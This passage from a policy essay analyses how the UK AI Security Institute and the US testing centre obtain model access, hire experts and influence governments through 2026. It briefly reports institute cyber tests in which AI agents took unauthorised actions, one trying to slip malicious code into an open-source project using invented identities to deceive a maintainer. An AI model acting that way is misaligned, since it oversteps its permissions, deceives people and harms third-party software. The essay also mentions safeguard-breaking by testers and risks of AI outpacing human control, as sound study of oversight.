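That changed with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK institute while giving access to similar American bodies. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed. The institute still had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it was testing before release at almost the same time. Henry de Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, and explained that Anthropic had given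 the model to no organisation outside the United States. Byrne's committee had first asked in July to meet the institute and was still trying to arrange a date (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with the British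 test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished testing Astra first or the administration applied its policy unevenly.

It is uncertain whether this policy explains the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it does. Anthropic's announcement, as reported by the Greek news site Enikos, also suggests this, since it described coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. But there are other possible explanations. Weeks before the launch, the UK institute had published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5, and Anthropic had responded to security failures by pausing some external cyber evaluations. British officials also saw signs of wider protectionism among American technology companies.

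On 12 October Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models". A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit called this a reversal of American policy. It said that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that a recent summit with King Charles deserved some of the credit. The Tribune reported that the summit, a meeting with AI developers, took place at Dumfries House in Scotland.

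In the announcement, Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not confirm that the institute had received Mythos 5.1, and according to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed that they had lost access to anything else. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and a Telegraph story about the reversal, not the time testers went without a particular model. If the institute received Mythos 5.1 on the day of Narayan's speech, it had waited 41 days after the launch.

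The Zero Energy test shows that by December OpenAI was again, or still, supplying its most capable models with the safeguards off. The Jakarta Post reported that the institute planned to try other companies' models on the same network. By then the institute was clearly still a tester of frontier models, but it had learned that a foreign government could interrupt its work.

### Industrial policy, trust and permission

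Closeness to industrial policy explains little of this record. The UK institute's access went from patchy to deep while it was part of DSIT, so its place in the department can't account for the change. In July 2026 it moved closer to the prime minister, and in September, for the first time, it did not get access to an Anthropic model. The growth agreement with Anthropic did not prevent this.

Ministers seem to matter, since they lobbied the White House and the policy changed afterwards. But they could have done the same for an institute outside the department that promotes AI. The king's meeting may have helped by bringing developers and ministers together, which doesn't require the institute to be in that department either. Nobody outside the talks knows whether Narayan also offered the companies help with investment in return.

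Trust in the testers is a better-supported explanation for access. Anthropic would have been foolish to give internal security information to people it thought careless, and it shared more as the institute gained experience. De Zoete wrote to Parliament that "trusted relationships" enabled the institute to test models representing large jumps in ability, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The same letter acknowledged the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. Trust seems to have been necessary for deep access, but it wasn't enough when the developer's own government objected.

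Washington's permission is the best single explanation for what happened in September and October 2026, but it doesn't explain 2024, when developers hadn't delivered access. British officials also had no published rule to appeal to. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the US administration refused to release its framework for AI security, and that groups from both left and right wrote to demand it. The US centre is close to the American executive, which matters a great deal for access to American models, but no reform of a British institute could give it that closeness.

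### A developer's choice in numbers

The closeness argument also implies that developers will stop sharing with a body that stays distant from them and judges them harshly. A small model with illustrative numbers shows when that would be true.

A developer voluntarily shares access to its model when it gains more from a test, such as a better product or reassured customers, than it expects to lose from a damaging finding. The expected loss is the chance of a damaging finding multiplied by the loss if there is one. Suppose the gain is 10 and a damaging finding would mean a loss of 100. If a lenient body has a 5% chance of producing such a finding, the expected loss is 5 and the developer shares access. If a strict body has a 20% chance, the expected loss is 20 and the developer refuses.

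A legal penalty changes the result. If refusing carries an expected penalty of 30, the developer shares, because sharing brings a net loss of only 10. Any expected penalty above 10 would be enough. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities impose it, so a fine of 300 with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement has the same effect as a certain fine of 30.

So far the model supports the view that strictness needs legal power behind it, but it assumes that a clean result is worth the same whichever body gives it. Suppose that one in five AI models has a damaging flaw, and that the strict body finds every such flaw while the lenient one finds a quarter of them, which gives the 20% and 5% above. A clean result from the lenient body lowers the chance that a model is flawed only from 20% to about 16%, while one from the strict body lowers it to zero. A bank choosing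 a model should therefore give much more weight to the strict body's result. If that raised b to 25, the developer would share without any legal threat.

The loss can also be reduced. A finding does less damage if the testers first report it privately and give the developer time to repair the flaw. If that cut L from 100 to 40, the strict body's expected loss would be 8 and the developer would share. A body can therefore ease developers' fears through its rules on timing and confidentiality without lowering its standards. However, the public would learn of the flaw later, and might never learn of it if the body has no duty to publish.

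| Illustrative case | Benefit | Expected loss from sharing | Expected penalty for refusing | Shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient body | 10 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Strict body | 10 | 20 | 0 | No |
| Strict body with a legal penalty | 10 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Strict body whose clean result reassures customers | 25 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Strict body that reports privately first | 10 | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Strict body with a legal penalty, against Washington's wishes | 10 | 70 | 30 | No |

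The last case adds a loss of 50 for annoying the White House. The developer would lose 60 by sharing and 30 by refusing, so it refuses and accepts the penalty. A British law could fail in this way even if it worked perfectly against a developer acting alone.

The case of Mythos 5.1 comes closest to a real test of the prediction. Shortly before Anthropic withheld it, the UK institute had reported on how AI agents, models that act through a computer without step-by-step instructions, behaved in cyber tests. According to Ticong, testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In one run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents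 internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the tests did not represent ordinary use.

The theoretical model predicts that an embarrassing report will be followed by a loss of access. I would be more convinced if Anthropic had cut off only the UK institute, but it had given Mythos 5.1 to no organisation outside the United States. Anthropic had also kept giving the institute access after its April findings on Mythos. The institute could still test OpenAI's models with the safeguards off and publish the alarming results in December, which is also evidence against the prediction. A finding that a model is very good at hacking may not hurt its developer much, because it also shows that the product is very capable. It is more clearly bad for business when a report finds that the model attacked a stranger's software without permission.

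A company that resents being compelled to give access can supply only the minimum, a drawback the table leaves out. A law can make the company open an API, but testers may also want a version of the model without refusals, quick answers from engineers and notice before the model changes. In the illustration, if poor cooperation halved the strict body's chance of a damaging finding from 20% to 10%, it would still find twice as many flaws as the lenient body with full cooperation. The lenient body would do better only if poor cooperation cut the strict body's chance by more than three-quarters. Nobody has measured how much poor cooperation reduces that chance in practice, and the effect would probably depend on how far the law covered the depth and time of testing as well as access to the model itself.

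### Legal powers and embedded evaluators

The European Union has some power to compel access to models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, to check whether the developer is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

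By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show how companies treat a tester they can't lawfully refuse. The Act covers models that developers offer in the EU, so a company could launch elsewhere first, as it could under a British law. And the Commission isn't fully insulated, because its AI Office, which supervises these models, sits in a directorate that also promotes European AI.

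The EU's code of practice also asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify which tools they should have. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and basic information for a minor update, grey-box access for a large increase in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. A rule like this would settle in advance some of what British testers now negotiate with each company. It would also reduce the advantage of being on good terms with the developer, because testers would be entitled to the same tools even if they had annoyed the company.

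Britain could pass its own law. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants powers to demand models, training data and documentation from developers as a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people. Such powers would have helped in 2024, when companies were ignoring their voluntary promises, but would have been less reliable in September 2026. A company facing a British order and a conflicting White House request might have chosen to lose its British customers. Mythos 5.1 had no British customers, because Anthropic wasn't offering it outside the United States. The institute also suggests aligning the law with the EU's, which would put a much larger market at stake.

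Developers have offered an alternative to both legal powers and short government tests. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to "pace the frontier" and committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators in its operations. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could follow a model through its development instead of fitting all the work into the week before launch. A White House request aimed at foreign testers also might not apply to an American evaluator.

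These evaluators would be closer to developers than any government institute is, so they would have the most to lose by offending them. The pledges are voluntary, and a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. In the model's terms, embedding could raise the benefit of testing because the developer would hear about flaws earlier, but it adds no penalty for refusal. A contract could add such a penalty by fixing the evaluators' term, guaranteeing their right to publish and requiring the company to give public reasons for any dismissal. A government body could hold the contract, so that the company would have to explain any dismissal to someone other than the evaluators.

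## Technical expertise

Even when a developer provides a model with its safeguards off, a safety body needs people who can design the tests, notice when the model is hiding an ability and decide whether a failure matters. Few people can do this well, and most of them could earn far more at the companies that build the models. According to the closeness argument, a safety body attracts them by hiring freely from developers and by offering work near the centre of power. Hiring from developers has helped both the British and American institutes. Closeness to politicians has helped the British institute hire, but it has repeatedly led the American institute to lose its leaders.

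### How the UK institute hires

When the UK institute opened in November 2023, it advertised for strategists, scientists and engineers at £85,000 to £135,000 a year. The average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack. *Research Director* (2025), an AI Security Institute job advert, gives £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual range for senior technical staff. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that £145,000, or about $195,000, was still the most that anyone below the senior leaders could earn, and that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2m a year would have taken a pay cut of about 90%.

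Even these salaries required special arrangements. The institute put the research director's post outside the government's pay framework for digital jobs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", and the employer contributes 28.97% of the base salary to their pensions.

The institute also had to hire quickly, because AI companies often take a candidate from application to first day in about a week. The civil service, however, must normally hold a fair and open competition. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service hiring, which has a legal power to allow exceptions. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a pilot of what it calls "class approvals",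 which let the institute hire a small number of people without open competition if the jobs and interviews met agreed conditions. The commission monitored the results, then expanded the pilot and raised the parent department's allowance for exceptions.

Political backing probably helped. The commission treated the institute's work as a government priority, and ministers can ask it to let them bring in specialists without competition for up to two years, as the minister Gould (2025) told Parliament in *Civil Servants*. But the commission has since offered class approvals to other organisations, so an employer doesn't need to share a department with people promoting AI to get them. Parliament could also give a safety body this freedom permanently, as it did for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research and hires outside the civil service.

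### Where the staff come from and where they go

Several of the AI Security Institute's senior people came from developers. Jade Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI, according to the institute's *About* page. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist until 2026, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute's adverts also mention former Anthropic staff, but don't give the proportion of testers who have worked at a developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Other senior staff came from Oxford and GCHQ, so a ban on hiring from developers would have deprived the institute of some of its best-known people but not all of its expertise.

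In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for leaving DeepMind for the civil service: progress on safety was too slow, and he could have more influence on policy at the institute than in a company's safety team. All but one of the people he consulted advised him to go. He was also relieved to stop worrying that his safety research might speed up AI development as a whole. The institute similarly offers recruits influence on policy and freedom from "product pressure". Both attractions depend on its being a public body that doesn't sell models, so for people like Irving, some distance from developers is part of the reason to apply.

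Irving expected to give up most of his technical research when he left DeepMind, because he thought it needed a developer's models and computing power. He later called this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Some experiments still need full access to a frontier model, but he came to think that company safety teams pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers could try others. A safety body that hired only from developers might therefore gain their blind spots as well as their skills.

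The institute needs models, however, and offers recruits pre-release access to several on its careers page. Access and expertise support each other, since good testers earn developers' trust and unreleased models attract good testers. If the institute lost access because of greater insulation, it would probably lose some staff as well.

Little is public about how long staff stay. The institute asks technical recruits for at least 12 months, and some of them call their time there a "tour of duty". A body with 100 technical staff has to replace 50 a year if they stay for an average of two years, and 25 a year if they stay for four.

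Turnover at the top has been high. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a more senior post in DSIT in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and Adam Beaumont of GCHQ took over temporarily. In August 2026 the institute named Henry de Zoete director, its third in about a year. Irving left that year for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit in California. The institute's strategy principal, Brigit Goebelbecker, also went to a nonprofit, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. None of these people left for a developer, but a few prominent departures are weak evidence of what the institute's more than 100 researchers will do next.

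De Zoete's appointment also shows that political experience can matter as much as technical skill. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) describes his earlier work for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and for the campaign to leave the European Union. He is also a technology entrepreneur who helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert, *Director AISI*, offered up to £162,500 for a director to run policy, national security and operations. Applicants could either have a strong understanding of AI or show that they could gain one quickly. At the same time, the institute advertised for a chief research officer of equal rank, who would need a significant record of AI research. This division lets ministers have a director they know and trust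 without putting that person in charge of the science.

### What politics cost the US centre

The American body hired well at first and still has some respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Its troubles have come mostly from politicians. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, resigned after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In February Axios reported that NIST, the centre's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees.

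Federal employees on probation, usually in their first year or two, have much weaker protection against dismissal. The US institute had started hiring only in 2024, so many of its specialists were probably still on probation. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people than reports had suggested, but the threat alone gave specialists with offers from developers a good reason to accept them.

In April 2026 the centre lost a new director, Collin Burns, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days. According to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to those ties and reports that he held the job for four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former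 Anthropic Researcher*, reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which was that it chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Neither account includes any criticism of his ability.

The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time because the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The administration seems to have objected to Anthropic in particular. A general concern about hiring from developers would explain the removal less well, because Christiano kept his job despite his history at OpenAI, although a director has more power than a head of research.

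Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. Fall may never have had full control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a Commerce official who said the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to manage it jointly around the time Fall arrived. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the Associated Press reported further departures but did not say how many.

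Both Britain and the United States recruited people from AI developers who knew how frontier models work. British politicians helped their institute hire and pay them, while politicians in Washington dismissed one and unsettled the rest. British ministers could remove a director of the institute over a former employer, but they have not done so. When Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI" (Computer Weekly). Ministers have mostly left the institute's experts alone, but have not assured them that this will continue.

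### Two accounts of the revolving door

Hiring from developers creates another risk, because many testers may later want to work for the companies whose models they test. Economists have two accounts of how this "revolving door" affects officials. An official may go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, or may be strict to demonstrate the skill that companies look for when they hire former officials. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI might stop looking for flaws too early, or try to become famous for breaking OpenAI's safeguards.

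Nobody has tested these accounts on AI evaluators, but there is evidence from other industries. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the public CVs of a sample of roughly 35,000 American bank regulators to compare their moves between government and private employers with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that strict enforcement gives officials skills that employers want. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more should have left when enforcement was relaxed. More people also joined the regulators when enforcement was intense, and that increase was larger.

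A weakness of the study's design is that it shows when people moved, but not how a particular regulator treated the bank that later hired them. Strict enforcement also tends to follow trouble in the banking system, when banks need more people who understand the rules anyway. The findings on retention may matter more for AI. More regulators left during booms, and their stays grew shorter over time, especially among the better educated. A safety body competing with developers for staff during an AI boom should expect to lose people however it is insulated.

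In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law. They examined the lawyers' work on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and measured strictness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally obtained tougher results, although there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

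This supports the view that officials can advance their careers by being strict, but it may only show that the most able lawyers won more and received more job offers. Most of the future employers were also law firms, not the companies accused of misleading investors. A law firm gains from hiring a former SEC lawyer whom its clients once feared, whereas an AI developer that hires a tester is hiring someone who has judged its own product.

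Patent examiners are closer to AI testers in that respect. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared US patent examiners' decisions on applications from companies that later hired them with their decisions on other applications, and with the decisions of colleagues who never moved to those companies. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to their future employers. At that rate, an examiner who normally approved 60 of every 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 from a future employer.

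Examiners were also more lenient towards companies that were merely plausible employers, and later patents cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. This pattern could arise without an explicit bargain. But the leniency was greatest in years when the companies were hiring, which is hard to explain if examiners simply admired a company's inventions and later applied to work there for the same reason.

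The SEC lawyers and the patent examiners probably differed because the lawyers' work was more visible. A lawyer who wins a large case gains a public reputation, while hardly anyone notices when an examiner approves an application that should have been rejected. AI testers make some decisions that the public will see and others that few people will notice.

| A tester's task | Who can check it | Likely effect of wanting a job at the developer |
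|---|---|---|
| Breaking a safeguard | Anyone who repeats the attack | More effort, since success displays skill |
| Deciding how serious a flaw is | Colleagues who see the evidence | Some risk of leniency |
| Deciding when to stop looking | Almost nobody | Greater risk of leniency |

A safety body that hires from developers should therefore worry more about who decides that a test is finished than about whether its best hackers will try hard. It could have a second team repeat a sample of the tests that found nothing, and have different people run each test and write its conclusions. These measures need more staff but don't require excluding anyone.

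AI testers also have fewer possible employers than patent examiners. If only a handful of companies build frontier models, offending one of them closes off a large part of the job market. Testers can instead work for universities or nonprofits, as Irving and Goebelbecker chose to do, but these rarely match developers' pay.

All three studies concern officials who left for private employers. None tests what happens when an agency hires someone from the industry, which is the kind of move that matters most to the closeness argument. Such a recruit may know a company's weaknesses and may still have friends there. The two directions are connected, though, because a researcher who leaves DeepMind for a two-year post is likely to think about the next job before starting. Short appointments make recruitment easier, but they also make people move between government and industry more often.

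### Whether insulation can build expertise

Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2007) give a reason to think insulation increases expertise. Their paper, *Slackers and Zealots*, uses a mathematical model of officials who decide whether to become experts. Acquiring expertise takes effort, and in the model it is useful mainly inside the agency, so other employers won't pay for it. Civil service salaries don't reward it much either, but a legislature can offer officials discretion, the freedom to use what they have learned to shape policy.

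That reward appeals only to officials who care about policy, the "zealots" of the title. "Slackers" care about their salary and an easy life, so they have no reason to learn more than the job demands. But even zealots will make the effort only if they expect to use what they learn, which they may be unable to do if a politician can dismiss them or take the decision away. Secure jobs and secure control over policy therefore encourage them to become experts.

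A simplified example shows how much security officials need. Suppose an official must put in effort worth 6 to learn a new testing method, and using it to influence policy is worth 10 to her. If the method has no value elsewhere, she learns it only if she thinks she has at least a 60% chance of keeping her influence. If a purge lowers her estimate to 50%, she won't learn it.

Developers will pay for much of the expertise in AI testing, unlike the expertise in Gailmard and Patty's model. Suppose the official could gain 4 by taking her skill to a developer if she lost her influence. She would then learn the method if she had at least a one-in-three chance of keeping her influence, so the same purge would not stop her from learning it, although she would be more willing to leave. For skills that developers value, political insulation probably helps more with keeping experts than with developing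 them. Insulation matters more for knowledge that only a government can use, such as how a secret assessment of a weapon threat should change a test.

The UK institute fits part of this account. Irving's stated motives are those of a zealot in Gailmard and Patty's sense, and he found that the rest of government gave the institute more freedom when it produced good results. But the institute attracted experts like him even though it had no legal protection. They seem to have joined because they expected ministers to let them get on with the work. Ministers could disappoint that expectation, as they did in February 2025 when they removed bias from the institute's priorities. Anyone who had spent the previous year learning to measure bias in models could no longer use that knowledge there.

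The US record fits the prediction better. In 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, removed one director and moved decisions towards the White House, and people left. But developers were also offering very high salaries, and Lucca and his co-authors found that regulators leave during booms anyway. Without figures on who left the US centre and why, it is impossible to say how much of the loss was due to politics. The Burns case is clearer, because the centre lost an expert who had accepted a lower-paid public job and had not been lured away by a competitor.

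In Gailmard and Patty's model, an agency also cannot be both expert and neutral, because it gets experts only by letting people with strong views influence policy. Many people who accept a 90% pay cut to test AI will be unusually worried about it, and an elected government that is less worried may reasonably object to giving them permanent control over decisions. The government could reduce this problem by protecting their jobs and their right to publish while letting ministers decide what to do with their findings. But this would also give zealots less of the influence that makes them willing to become experts. Secure jobs would protect slackers too, and in a fast-moving field a tester who stops learning soon becomes useless. Fixed terms of perhaps five years would give experts some protection without keeping everyone for life.

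### Divestment, recusal and cooling-off periods

Governments can deal with many conflicts of interest without banning the hiring of people from AI developers. They can require officials to sell any investment that the job might affect, recuse themselves from decisions that involve a former employer, and, after leaving, observe a cooling-off period before joining certain companies.

Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the beginning of 2023 and might soon be worth $900bn. A $100,000 stake would have grown to $22.5m over that rise, ignoring dilution from new shares. Hogarth described his choice as "expensive". Selling removed his direct financial interest in Anthropic's success, but a rule requiring everyone to sell would deter some researchers who hold valuable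 shares. American law reduces the cost by letting many federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell. Such a rule also cannot stop people from hoping to return to a former employer, so it works best alongside limits on their later jobs.

Recusal loses less expertise than keeping someone out of the job, but it can still waste the knowledge that made them worth hiring. A former Anthropic researcher may be the best person to suggest where a new Claude model might fail. A sensible rule would let her suggest tests but leave colleagues to rate the results and decide what to publish. Federal ethics rules already require many new officials to stand aside for a year from specific matters involving a former employer. Burns could have done this and left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. That would have been awkward for a director, because so much of the centre's work in 2026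 concerned Anthropic, but the centre would have kept his expertise for everything else. Recusal is also harder in a small team, where the person who has to stand aside may be the only specialist in a subject.

Cooling-off periods address the leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, because they delay the reward. They can also put people off joining. American banking law uses a narrow rule, under which a senior examiner who led the supervision of a bank for two or more of her last 12 months in government may not work for that bank for a year after leaving, but can join a different one. Britain's Business Appointment Rules require civil servants to seek permission for some outside jobs within one or two years of leaving, depending on their rank, although the government has had few ways to punish people who ignore them.

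A safety body could use the American rule for testers who had recently led work on a developer's models, and pay them while they waited. Six months' pay at the UK institute's usual salary ceiling is £72,500. If 25 technical staff left in a single year for developers whose models they had tested, this would cost about £1.8m, less than 3% of the institute's £66m annual budget. The institute could often avoid this cost by moving staff who planned to leave onto other companies' models in their final months.

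## Influence on governments and developers

A safety body with access to a model and staff able to test it still needs someone to act on the results. It can advise ministers and officials in private, publish its findings, or report flaws to the developer and leave it to fix them. The UK institute has had some success with all three, and the US centre has had much less.

Private advice works only if a decision-maker wants to hear it. Political insulation could make that less likely, because a minister may confide less in a director he didn't choose and can't dismiss. Publication needs political insulation most, because a minister who can block reports will be most tempted to block the embarrassing ones. Fixing a model depends on the developer's engineers, who must take the finding seriously and share enough about the model for testers to check the fix. Distance from developers could slow that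 work, but limits on ministers' power would hardly affect it.

Separating AI safety bodies from the promotion of AI should do little harm to their model access, expertise or influence, since testers outside a department responsible for economic growth could still brief the prime minister or call a developer's engineers.

| Route to influence | Separation from promotion | Political insulation | Distance from developers |
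|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Little effect if ministers still listen | May make ministers less willing to listen | Makes the advice more credible |
| Published findings | Removes one reason to hold back bad news | Protects the right to publish | Fewer secrets to keep, but perhaps less to report |
| Fixes by developers | Little effect | Little effect | May slow cooperation |

The threat of publication also encourages fixes. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software often set a deadline for repairing it before they publish it. Project Zero, Google's team for this work, normally allows 90 days. A safety body can set such a deadline only if it is able to publish.

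### Flaws that developers fix

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. In July 2026 Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable. Both listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has identified dozens in total by testing models before release.

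System cards are a better record of what testers found than of what companies repaired. The developer writes the card and has good reason to mention flaws it has already dealt with, because customers like to hear that a government tester caught them in time. The US centre may also have reported flaws that the companies left out or that officials thought too sensitive to publish. The clearest evidence of a repair is Anthropic's statement in 2025 that it had changed its defences after government researchers tested them.

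Safeguards appear to have improved. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort an expert needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. But the comparison covers only certain kinds of harmful request, and it can't separate the institute's contribution from work the developers would have done anyway. The testers also found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

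Companies fix flaws most readily when the fix takes little work. Blocking a trick that gets past a filter may take an engineer a few days, and it improves the product. If testers conclude that a model needs another three months of work, the developer stands to lose revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. The UK institute can recommend the extra work but can't require it. Its staff may get on well with a company's engineers, but engineers don't usually decide launch dates. To delay a launch, testers will generally need help from someone with power over the company.

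### Inside the British government

British ministers have been quick to use the institute's findings. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* cited the institute's conclusion that Mythos was substantially better at cyber-attacks than any model it had previously assessed. Ministers also passed on the institute's estimate that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

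That finding concerned an American product, and the government lost nothing by repeating it. The institute's trends report was less convenient for ministers who want people to use AI, since it found weaknesses in every system, but they published it anyway. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, presented the evidence as a way to unlock AI's "benefits for growth, better public services and national renewal". As far as outsiders can tell, sharing a department with AI's promoters has affected how the government presents the institute's findings more than the findings themselves.

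The institute also works through agencies that can do things it can't. When the UK government renamed it in 2025, ministers announced that it would assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on protecting their networks. Its joint team with the Home Office was to support a new law against owning AI tools designed to make images of child sexual abuse. Transformer reports that the institute also contributes to regulators' work. None of these partnerships requires the institute to sit beside a growth taskforce, although being part of the government probably makes it easier to share secret information.

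Jade Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, which gave the institute a more personal route to Downing Street. She could take a test result to the prime minister without waiting for a minister or a committee. But her double role does not seem to have made AI a priority for Andy Burnham. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's judgement that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. He did give Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, and told the Commons in September that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government, according to LBC. But he showed the most concern in late November, two months after Leung stopped being his adviser.

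Parliament has waited longer for the institute's attention. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Liam Byrne complained that nobody had confirmed the Commons business committee's request for a meeting for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Ministers were reorganising the institute's department at the time, which may explain part of the delay, but a body that answered to Parliament would still have had a strong reason to reply sooner.

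### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. They argued that because AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

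The next day Burnham read the conclusion, including the admission of uncertainty, to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other Commons committees. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The technical team, only three years old, got about as good a hearing as it could have hoped for.

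A cyber-attack influenced Burnham as well as the letter. It had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and he believed that the attackers had used AI. Tom Ough, an UnHerd journalist quoted in The Week, thought it had taken both to get the prime minister "truly exercised". Burnham had also telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. Downing Street credited those conversations, as well as the institute's advice, for his view that AI might soon develop with little human involvement. The developers therefore had the same private access to him as the people who test their models.

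The episode is good evidence that Burnham trusts the institute, but weaker evidence that the institute could contradict him. He decided the public should see the letter, and it supported a campaign he was about to launch. A letter arguing that Britain's voluntary agreements had failed would have been a harder test. His announcement also included no new duty on developers to submit models for testing. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. The bill he promised to pass concerns the cyber-security of essential services, data centres and IT providers.

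On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. WSOC-TV mentions both the delay and the phone call but does not connect them. A company would probably need more than a weekend to plan such a pause.

### How Washington sidelined the US centre

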